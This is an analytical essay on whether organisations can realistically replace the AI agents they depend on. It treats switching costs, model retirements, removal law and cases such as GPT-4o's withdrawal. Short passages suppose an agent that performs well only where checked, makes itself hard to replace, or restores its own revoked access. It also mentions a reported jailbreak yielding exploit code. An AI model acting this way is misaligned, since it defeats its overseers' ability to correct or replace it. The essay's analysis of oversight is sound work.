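# Replaceability as a test of human authority over AI agents

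## What it means to replace an AI agent

An AI agent is replaceable if the people in charge can dismiss it and pass its work to another agent, or to people, who will do it acceptably. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, within a role someone has given it. For example, it pays an invoice or turns down an application, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. The agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts and who claims authority over it. Replaceability is a test of that claim, much as one might judge a firm's hold over a supplier by asking whether the firm could buy elsewhere.

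The test matters because a principal can own an agent and still be unable to do without it. For example, an organisation may own its agents outright and be free to switch them off at any time, but have let go the staff who used to do the work years ago and have no other system that could take over. If it switched the agents off, it would stop functioning within the day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this predicament, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access to the machines but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. In their view, people must be able to reverse the delegation in practice, and a nominal right to withdraw it is not enough. They do not think this outcome is inevitable. Fallback systems, staff who still know the work and tested changeover procedures all make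 an interruption less disruptive.

Such an organisation has the recognised right to decide (formal authority) but may have little effective control over the decisions (real authority).

An agent's willingness to shut down does not by itself make it replaceable, because whether its principal can manage without it depends on what else the principal has. The forum post *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* defines a "shutdownable" AI as one that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent it, and argues that people could lose their influence for good even if every powerful system met that definition.

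Counting how much work agents do also doesn't help much in judging human authority over them. Another forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that people would not necessarily be disempowered if everyone used AI to write all of their code. An office that runs entirely on agents but could replace them next month is arguably better placed than one that uses only one agent, for one task that nobody else can do.

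Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This can happen when an agent that nobody can replace starts doing its job badly, even if it doesn't scheme or resist. The definition is wider than replaceability, because a principal whose irreplaceable agent serves it perfectly is still achieving its goals. Replaceability concerns what that principal could do if the service got worse.

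### The benefits office

In an invented example, a public benefits office uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 claims a month. The agent is worth $500,000 a month when it does as the office asks, and the best alternative agent is worth $450,000. Switching would incur a one-time cost of $1.2 million, and the office plans over 24 months.

The office is the principal, the agent that now does the work is the incumbent, and the firm that supplies the model or service the agent runs on is the provider. The 1.2 million dollars is the switching cost, which is the one-time cost, in money, time and lost work, of moving from the incumbent to a replacement. Together, the figures determine the office's tolerated shortfall, which is the most value the incumbent can withhold each month before the office would gain by replacing it.

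Real agencies have described much more modest uses than the invented office's. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out benefit claims for review, but says its staff will make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for the agency's core work, provided that it governed and tested them. He also warned that agents can do things nobody expects, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*.

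### Four replacements

An agent depends on several layers: chips, a cloud service, a model, the software around the model, and the organisation's own data and procedures. The software around the model, which researchers call a harness or a scaffold, gives the model information and tools and may check its actions before they take effect. A principal can change some layers and keep others, so "we could replace it" may mean any of four things.

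| Replacement | What changes | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version from the same provider | The model | The provider, the agent software, the office's data and procedures |
| Another provider's model | The model and its provider | The agent software, the office's data and procedures |
| A different agent system | The agent software | Often the model |
| People | The model and the agent software both go | The office's data, and its procedures if staff still know them |

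Moving to a newer version of the model looks easiest, since the office may have to change little more than the model's name in its settings. The move can also happen without the office's consent, in which case the office has exercised no authority. Providers retire old models, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that they can alter a hosted model without changing the address customers use to reach it.

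In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. In the benefits office, an upgrade might likewise improve the handling of claims overall but cause errors in claims from the self-employed, for example. With the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same benchmark fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but hardly at all when minor formatting errors were ignored. Such errors might disrupt payment software, though a caseworker would read past them.

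Going back to the old version can also lose correct answers. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. With one set of instructions, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, and switching back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. The second figure is higher partly because a better model has more correct judgements to lose, but an office that relied on those judgements would still have to do without them.

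A smooth upgrade is also weak evidence that the office could leave its provider, and vice versa. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Verint, a business software firm whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model close to retirement. Two OpenAI models were ruled out as replacements because they could not keep to the output format that the product required. Of the remaining candidates, Anthropic's own successor, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the most accurate answers, but it was unavailable in three of the four regions that the team listed outside the United States. Verint so settled on Qwen3-32B as its main model, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involved files. Success with one outside provider would have been a poor guide to success with another.

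Casey and colleagues found that the firm's old instructions to the model carried over surprisingly well. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that instructions tuned to one model's mistakes mostly brought another model no gain or a slight loss, with accuracy down by 1.4% on average. Both findings can hold if tuning adds a little that suits only one model and leaves the rest of the instructions usable. However, Verint's service only answered questions, and an agent that also issues payments has more connections that a change of model could break.

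The office might keep the same model but get quite different work if it changed the agent system. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the same models in several systems on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. One mundane cause was that PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs across two benchmarks the agent was stuck waiting for a command that never finished. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a wider gap, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 68% in one system and 34% in another. However, different teams built such systems on different budgets, and the figures cannot show which component caused the gap.

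*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Three models ranked in the same order on AI research tasks under three choices of agent software, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. The effect evidently varies with the task and the systems, so a benefits office would want evidence from work like its own.

The closest evidence comes from *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which reports an experiment at a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. Four models each handled 156 cases in five kinds of agent software. The share of correct cases differed between the best and worst software by 11.5 percentage points for one model and 1.9 for another, but the evidence that models differ in how much the software affects them was suggestive at best (p = 0.07). With every kind of software, the agents had trouble counting the 14 days customers had to withdraw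 from a credit agreement, and the four models got only 67% to 71% of withdrawal cases right. Benefit claims also have deadlines, so if the office bought new agent software but kept the model, the agent could well still miscount the days.

The office could switch to an agent from a new firm without noticing that the same model was still deciding its claims. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

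Whether people could take over depends on how many caseworkers remain and what they still know, and none of these measurements covers that. The British department's staff still decide the claims that its model selects, so the department could presumably drop the model and carry on. But doing so would not show whether a rival's model could select the claims instead.

### Right, ability and willingness

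When the head of a benefits office tells a minister that the office can dismiss its AI agent whenever it likes, she may mean one of three things. She may mean that the office has the right to do so under the law, the contract and its own rules. She may mean that it has the ability, because someone can cut off the agent's access and a replacement can take over the claims. Or she may mean that the office would do it if given cause. Each of these can be true while the others are false. A technician with the right password may be able to disable the agent without having the right to. An organisation may have the right but lack the ability, because it has no staff or spare system to take over the work. And an office with a sound contract and a working alternative may still put up with bad decisions for years, because whoever ordered the switch would have to answer for the bill and the backlog.

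*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. The paper asks organisations for a named decision-maker, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested, and it calls an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact".

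Replacing an agent, however, requires more than stopping it, because its work must continue. A rocket can wait on the pad when a launch controller holds it, but benefit claimants still need their money on Friday if the office stops its agent. The office could pass a shutdown test on a quiet Sunday without learning whether a replacement could handle Monday's claims. To find out, it would need a replacement drill, a planned exercise in which it withdraws the incumbent and a replacement does the work.

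The claim about willingness is conditional. It concerns what an office would do if its agent began to reject valid claims, or to decide them by a rule the office never asked for. An office that is content with its agent and has no thought of dismissing it may still have plenty of authority over it. Whether the office would replace the agent if it did go wrong depends largely on what switching would cost, and on whether the person deciding would bear that cost or only the blame for it.

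An exit is credible if the principal could dismiss the agent and would choose to if it had cause. It is nominal if the principal has a formal right to dismiss the agent but lacks the means or the will. The benefits office's exit is credible against some failures and nominal against others. The office has an alternative agent nearly as good as the incumbent, so it would surely switch if the incumbent stopped work altogether, but it would hardly spend 1.2 million dollars to switch over a few botched claims. An exit is more credible the smaller the loss that would move the principal to switch.

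## Why the power to dismiss is evidence of authority

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) treated power as a feature of the relation between two parties, rather than of either party alone. On his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants what A can provide, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, which includes how much B would have to give up to switch. An employee with other job offers, for instance, depends less on the present employer if taking one of them would mean giving up little.

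Emerson illustrated this with two children, each of whom has only the other to play with. A third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the original playmate less, and Emerson predicted he would slowly come to dominate their games, even if neither understood why. A benefits office is in the same position as that child when it finds a second agent that can decide claims. Emerson also reported experiments in which people conformed to a group more if they had more invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them.

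Under Emerson's theory, an office that can replace its AI agent depends on it less, so the agent (or the provider behind it) has less power over the office. Emerson would have measured the office's power over the agent separately, by how much the agent depends on the office, and a piece of software may not want anything that the office could give or refuse. Replaceability is therefore better evidence that the agent and its provider have little leverage over the office than that the agent will follow orders.

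Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to reduce its disadvantage. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or deprive the stronger party of alternatives, typically by joining with others who depend on it. Replaceability concerns the second. The office can hardly want fewer claims decided, but it could become a more valuable customer to its provider or bargain jointly with other benefits offices.

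He distinguished all four from getting used to the situation. The weaker party may revise its values until the other's demands no longer hurt, but it remains as dependent as before and as exposed to the next demand. An office whose agent wrongly rejects one claim in twenty might come to regard that error rate as normal and stop complaining. An assessor who took the silence for satisfaction would miss that the office still had no alternative.

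*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 account of two responses to bad service, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining), and of how loyalty shapes the relation between them. The benefits office would normally complain to its provider before considering replacing the agent, and it could expect a better hearing if the provider knew it could leave. Wu cites a similar argument about online platforms, that users who cannot take their data elsewhere have less bargaining power when prices or services change. The office's influence may therefore depend on its ability to leave, even if it only ever complains.

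In the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of formal and real authority, real authority depends mainly on information. A superior who knows too little about the options does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, provided that their interests are close enough, so the subordinate has the real authority. A lack of alternatives to the subordinate can produce much the same result. The head of an office who knows that the agent is rejecting valid claims, but has nobody else to decide them, is hardly better able to stop it than one who doesn't know.

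### Removal in American law

American judges have made the argument more bluntly, though only about human officials. In 1985 Congress gave the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, a central part in making automatic spending cuts. The President appoints the Comptroller General, but only Congress could remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that giving him this role broke the separation of powers, because Congress would in practice control an officer who was carrying out the laws. The Court quoted the lower court's view that a serving officer must fear and obey whoever can remove him, not whoever appointed him.

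Defenders of the arrangement replied that nobody could judge the effect of the removal power until Congress used it. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the Comptroller General presumably wanted to keep his job and was therefore already subservient to Congress. If that is right, a removal power can be evidence of authority even when it has not been used. Justice White, dissenting, treated the power as nominal because removal would require bipartisan support that was harder to achieve than impeachment. The majority answered that grounds such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to cover almost anything Congress disliked, and so treated the threat of removal as credible.

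The Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. In June 2026, six of the nine justices held that the President may remove at will the officials who exercise executive power on his behalf, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners like her. They relied on James Madison's idea of a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the President and the President depends on the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling probably also ends such protections at other commissions with similar powers.

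The majority left open whether the rule covers the Federal Reserve and certain specialised courts. According to Ballotpedia, the justices voted 5–4 the same day to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in her post while she fights her dismissal in court.

Both rulings concern who ought to be able to dismiss an official, so they are weak evidence about how officials behave. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had no formal statutory protection from removal but had generally kept their independence in practice. Officials evidently have little to fear from a power that nobody expects the President to use.

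The President has the right to remove an official even if he cannot replace him. The Chief Justice once sat on the board of the national mint, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* pointed out that a President who removed him from the board could not have appointed another Chief Justice as a replacement. The majority saw no constitutional problem, because the President would be responsible either for the member he kept or for the members who remained. The benefits office, however, could not leave its agent's position unfilled.

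### How much the office would tolerate

The tolerated shortfall, D, is a rough measure of the office's dependence on the incumbent. Let Vi be the monthly value of the incumbent when it does as the office asks, and Va the monthly value of the best alternative, both after fees. Let C be the one-off cost of switching (broken down in a later section) and T the number of months the office plans for. Suppose the incumbent begins to fall short by x dollars a month, whether by mistake or deliberately.

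Over the whole period, keeping the incumbent is worth (Vi − x) × T to the office. Switching is worth Va × T − C. The office gains by switching if

Va × T − C > (Vi − x) × T.

Dividing both sides by T and rearranging gives

x > (Vi − Va) + C/T.

The right-hand side is the tolerated shortfall:

**D = (Vi − Va) + C/T**

For the benefits office, the alternative is worth $50,000 a month less than the incumbent, and the $1.2 million switching cost adds another $50,000 a month over 24 months. D is therefore $100,000 a month, or 20% of the incumbent's value. At exactly that shortfall, the incumbent would deliver $400,000 a month, or $9.6 million over two years. Switching would also yield $9.6 million, because the alternative would deliver $10.8 million, minus the $1.2 million switching cost.

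So the incumbent could cost the office $99,000 a month for two years, almost $2.4 million in total, without giving it a financial reason to switch. A provider could take the same amount openly by raising its fees.

D depends heavily on how far ahead the office looks, even if the agents and the switching cost stay the same.

| Months planned for | Switching cost per month | Tolerated shortfall per month | Share of incumbent's value |
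|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| 12 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 30% |
| 6 | $200,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 3 | $400,000 | $450,000 | 90% |

A director who expects to leave in six months has reason to tolerate two and a half times as much underperformance from the incumbent as one who expects to stay for two years. If the office planned less than about 2.7 months ahead, it would not gain by replacing the incumbent even if the incumbent stopped work altogether.

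The formula is an illustration based on standard reasoning about switching costs, and the 20% does not come from any published index. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites two older results from that literature: switching costs give firms market power over customers they have already won, and firms tend to invest in winning customers and then profit from them. If AI providers behave likewise, the benefits office might get excellent service in its first year and learn only later what its D was worth to the provider.

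The formula assumes that the alternative works at full value from the first month, that it does not share the incumbent's fault, and that the office notices the shortfall. If the office's checks detect only half of the shortfall, the true figure can reach $200,000 a month before the office sees the $100,000 that would make it switch. D also includes only the losses that the office counts. When the agent wrongly rejects a claim, much of the loss falls on the claimant and may never appear in the office's accounts, so the office may tolerate much greater losses than the public would.

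### Dismissals that failed

In November 1834 King William IV dismissed the Whig government of Lord Melbourne, as he had the right to do. He made Sir Robert Peel prime minister, but Peel's Conservatives were a minority in the House of Commons. They gained seats at the next election but still fell short of a majority. After repeated defeats in the Commons, Peel resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back. No British monarch has dismissed a prime minister since.

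The king had a capable replacement who was willing to take the job, but the job required the support of the Commons, which the king could not supply. In terms of the formula, he had greatly overestimated Va.

The board of OpenAI made a comparable mistake about C in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody seriously disputed its right to do so, and it named two interim chief executives within three days. But Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there, so replacing him now meant losing almost the whole staff. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

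People who rely on an AI model can defend it, just as Melbourne and Altman had supporters who could act for them. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. According to Wu, the company later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their existing work over and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and that decision was also controversial.

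Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and concluded that users do not necessarily find a newer version of a model an effective replacement for the older one. The posts came from people who had joined a campaign, so they can't show how many other users felt the same. Still, OpenAI reversed its first removal of the older model, even though it owned both models and had almost complete technical control over them.

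A failed dismissal may leave the principal worse off than if it had never tried. The incumbent returns, everyone has seen that the principal could not manage without it, and the people who ordered the dismissal may have lost their jobs. A benefits office that dismissed its agent and had to ask the provider to restore it a few days later would presumably not get better terms.

### Whether software can fear dismissal

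The reasoning in *Bowsher* depends on an officer who wants to keep his job. An AI agent may have no such wish, in which case the threat of dismissal would not deter it. If it did want to avoid replacement, the threat might do harm, because the agent might work well only where the office was likely to check, or organise the work so that no other agent could easily take it over. An assessor should therefore give the office little credit for deterring its agent.

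Dismissal can instead work by selection, which doesn't require the agent to fear removal. In the 1789 congressional debate that the Supreme Court relied on in *Slaughter*, Representative Fisher Ames said that a President must be able to choose his assistants and remove them when they no longer have the qualifications for which he appointed them. Similarly, if an agent becomes worse at deciding claims, the office can replace it with a better one.

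Selection is in one respect more effective with software than with people, because replacing the agent changes how the office decides all 10,000 claims, whereas dismissing a poor caseworker improves only one caseload. For the same reason, a bad choice can do more harm. Unlike deterrence, selection has no effect unless the office uses its power to dismiss. An office that has kept the same agent for five years without comparing it with anything else hasn't selected it in any useful sense.

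The power to dismiss an agent may also work by putting pressure on its provider, whose managers do mind losing customers. In Burnat and Davidson's model of this, a vendor chooses how open to make its AI system to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Its customer then chooses how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, and a high switching cost makes that harder. So the customer monitors less, and the vendor, facing less risk of a penalty, puts less effort into reducing harm.

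In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm would be 0.60 if the vendor did nothing. It was 0.37 with a switching cost of 9, on the model's own scale, and 0.27 with a switching cost of 1. When they added strong independent audits, it fell to zero. They chose the parameters and did not fit them to data, so only the direction of the effects matters here. That direction is worrying for an office with a high D, because the office most exposed to a shortfall would also have the least reason to look for one.

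The audits are some evidence against using replaceability to measure how well an agent will behave. In the model, strong enough audits work no matter how high the switching cost is, because a regulator can penalise the vendor even if the customer cannot leave. But the office would then be relying on the regulator's authority rather than its own.

How much a provider cares about one customer also varies. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after a public campaign, but a complaint from a single benefits office might not have had the same effect. Selection is the safest basis for the test because it requires nothing of the agent or the provider. The office only needs to be able to tell good work from bad and have a better alternative available.

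### Authority without replaceability

Governments cannot dismiss tenured judges at will, yet few people would say that a country with independent courts has lost control of them. So perhaps authority doesn't require the power to dismiss.

The best reply is that a judge is not the government's agent. The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that Congress may forbid the President to dismiss certain judges because they do not exercise his power. Lawmakers give judges tenure to keep politicians from directing their decisions, which would make little sense if the power to dismiss had nothing to do with control. If the benefits office set up an agent to hear appeals against its own decisions, it might sensibly choose to give up authority over appeals by giving up the power to dismiss that agent at will.

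The courts show that there are other means of control. A higher court can overturn a ruling without removing the judge, and a legislature can change the law that the judge applies. The office could likewise overrule its agent on a disputed claim or rewrite the agent's instructions. That may be enough for occasional errors. But if new instructions did not fix a fault that affected most of the 10,000 monthly claims, the office would need enough staff to decide those claims again, and with that many staff it could largely do without the agent.

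If an agent would carry out any lawful order, including orders to change how it works or to stop, the office has a great deal of authority over it even if nobody can replace it. Replaceability is therefore not strictly necessary for authority, but it is hard to find out whether an agent would always obey. Emerson observed that power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather resist. Years of smooth service may mean that the agent obeys, or only that the office has never given it an order it would rather resist. The office could test the agent with unwelcome orders, but it would have to assume that the agent behaves the same way outside tests.

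An office that trusts its agent completely still has reason to keep an alternative, because the provider can withdraw the agent. OpenAI, for example, gave ChatGPT's users about two weeks' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o. An office given the same notice would have only that long to find a replacement, however obedient its agent was.

### Replaceability without authority

Suppose the office can choose among five agents and switch easily, but all five reject the same valid claims. It can dismiss any of them and still cannot get those claims paid. The office passes the test if we simply count alternatives, although it has no control over the decision that matters.

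The definition of replaceability answers part of this objection. A replacement has to do the work acceptably, so if the office wants to dismiss the incumbent for rejecting valid claims, an agent that rejects the same claims doesn't count. If every alternative has that fault, the office has no replacement, even though it may have five when the complaint is about slow decisions or a rise in fees. This makes the test harder to carry out, because an assessor can no longer just count suppliers and has to find out how much of the incumbent's fault each alternative would reproduce.

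Or suppose that the alternatives differ, but the office dismisses an agent only when another AI agent advises it to. This adviser reads the decisions, reports on their quality and recommends replacements, and the head of the office signs whatever it sends her. She has a credible exit from the agent that decides claims, but she is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, and the adviser has most of the real authority over who does the work.

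Being able to dismiss the adviser too would not solve the problem, since she would need some reason to think that its advice was bad. A second adviser might supply one, but she would then have to judge between the two. It would be better to give her evidence that comes from neither. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims themselves each month, without seeing the agent's answers, and compare the results. They would need to know the rules well enough to recognise a wrongly rejected claim, and to be free to tell her about it, but they would not have to be faster or even more accurate overall than the agent. An office without such people could change agents every month and still leave the real decision to whichever system advised it.

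## Establishing who can dismiss the agent

The head of the benefits office has the right to dismiss its agent, but she may not know how to cut off its access, her ministry may have to approve any new contract, and the provider could withdraw the agent next month even if she wanted to keep it. So instead of asking only who can dismiss the agent, an assessor should ask four questions about each layer it depends on: who has the right to stop using the layer, who is technically able to, who could veto the decision, and who could withdraw the layer against the office's wishes.

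If the office rents a model through a cloud firm and runs it in agent software from a third company, the answers might look like this.

| Layer | Has the right to stop using it | Can do so technically | Can veto | Can withdraw it against the office's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Head of the office, but only by leaving the cloud firm | Cloud firm | Ministry, which approves new contracts | Cloud firm |
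| Cloud service | Head of the office | IT administrator | Ministry | Cloud firm |
| Model | Head of the office | IT administrator, by cancelling the access key | Ministry | Provider, cloud firm or a government |
| Agent software | Head of the office | IT administrator | Ministry | Software company |
| Data and procedures | Head of the office, within benefits law | Database administrator | Minister | Cloud firm, if it holds the only copy |

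The IT administrator appears in three rows. If she is the only person who knows how to cancel the access key, the office cannot dismiss its agent while she is on holiday. The ministry's veto covers only new contracts, so the head of the office could stop the agent without asking anyone. But claimants would still need their money, so the office would need a replacement, and the ministry could block that contract. This gives the ministry nearly as much power as a veto over the dismissal would.

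The agent should not appear in the table. But an agent that maintains the office's software might hold the administrator's credentials and could then restore its own access. The assessor should check for this, because some models have acted against instructions in tests when they faced replacement.

Most of the names in the last column belong to outsiders. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) calls the provider's position "constitutive control", meaning that the provider can determine how an AI responds, change this unilaterally, and end the service. Lange writes about AI companions, whose users may come back to find what seems to them a different personality under the same name. Such a product often combines models, filters and memory from several companies, and Lange notes that each component is another place where the provider could change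 it. A benefits office is unlikely to be emotionally attached to its agent, but a provider could likewise change how the agent decides claims.

### Routine retirements

Providers often withdraw models, usually with notice. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers that on 11 December it would remove GPT-5 from its API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives six months as OpenAI's usual notice for generally available models. After 11 December, software that still requests GPT-5 gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working the same day, so an office that had spent a year training GPT-5 on its rules would lose that work.

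Google has handled some retirements differently. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains that Google planned to send requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026. Payments would continue, which is an advantage for claimants, but a new agent could be deciding claims without anyone at the office having chosen it. With an error message, the office would at least know that its agent had gone.

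The cloud firm's name belongs in the model row because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they resell, so two offices using the same model could lose it at different times. The office could remove the provider's name from that row by running an open model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own machines. It would then have to maintain those machines and would still depend on another company for the chips.

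### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. During that time the company could change or remove the model. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days.

On the day it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 7 August 2025, OpenAI had the model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration for GPT-5. OpenAI soon restored the model because users protested.

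But the users had not won control over it. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Four days later it also removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available to developers dated from November 2024, so even people willing to pay for API access could not get the later GPT-4o back.

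OpenAI dismissed its own product, but for the users this was a withdrawal, because someone else ended a service they wanted to keep. They mostly used GPT-4o as a chatbot, but a firm whose agent ran on the same model would have depended on OpenAI in the same way.

The best evidence of what the users wanted comes from Wu, who collected #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The 61,846 posts were in 38 languages and came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Wu defined the themes, reasons and demands that a post might contain, then had GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, apply the definitions to the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

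Users made a specific demand in just under half of these posts. In 46% of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 12%, they asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate substitute. They were evidently objecting to how OpenAI had used its power as well as to the loss of the model.

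Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional connection and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all classified posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Wu takes this to mean that users were questioning whether any replacement would do, not how to switch to one. That may be right, but people who found a good alternative had less reason to keep posting, so a sample of posts under the hashtag would probably have missed them.

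The percentages are also provisional. Wu had checked only the classification of reasons, using one human coder on a sample of 200 posts. The overlap between the coder's labels and the majority labels from five models averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean identical labels. This is enough to show that the protest had several causes, but not to rank causes a few percentage points apart.

Wu suggests that large organisations can often protect themselves from such changes through contracts and technical resources, which individual users usually lack. A benefits office should be able to negotiate a notice period. The next case suggests that it should also read the rest of the contract.

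### Cursor's new owner

Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a custom contract with OpenAI and had used its models for nearly four years. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing, but said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to the contract because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but would not supply any future models in the meantime.

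Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his firm had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still have used those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Because OpenAI was closing one route to its models, an assessor would want to know whether the office had another.

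The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI said the deal put stronger protections on how customers could use its models and their outputs. Neither company published the financial terms.

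OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Perhaps it found that it had too much to lose by leaving a popular coding tool, in which case its threat to leave was less credible than it had looked in August. Or the threat may have won protections that SpaceX would otherwise have refused. Either way, Cursor could wait, because about 95% of its traffic already went to other models. The benefits office sends every claim to one agent and would have spent those 76 days looking for another.

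### An order from the government

A government can withdraw a model that its provider wants to supply and its customers want to use. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the order, and describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

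American users also lost access, although the order did not cover them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and new ones went to another Claude model. Customers on older Claude models were unaffected.

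Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received no details of the national security concern but understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Tech Portal traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that no company could release an advanced model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

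The Commerce Department first allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The same Fable 5 model returned the next day with a new filter, which sends requests that resemble the reported jailbreak to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

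Access was off for 19 days. If the benefits office had relied on Fable 5 with no fallback, about 6,300 claims would have piled up. No notice period in its contract would have helped, since Anthropic had no notice. The assessor should therefore record the shortest notice that anyone in the last column could give, as well as the notice the provider has promised.

### Limits on the office's right to dismiss

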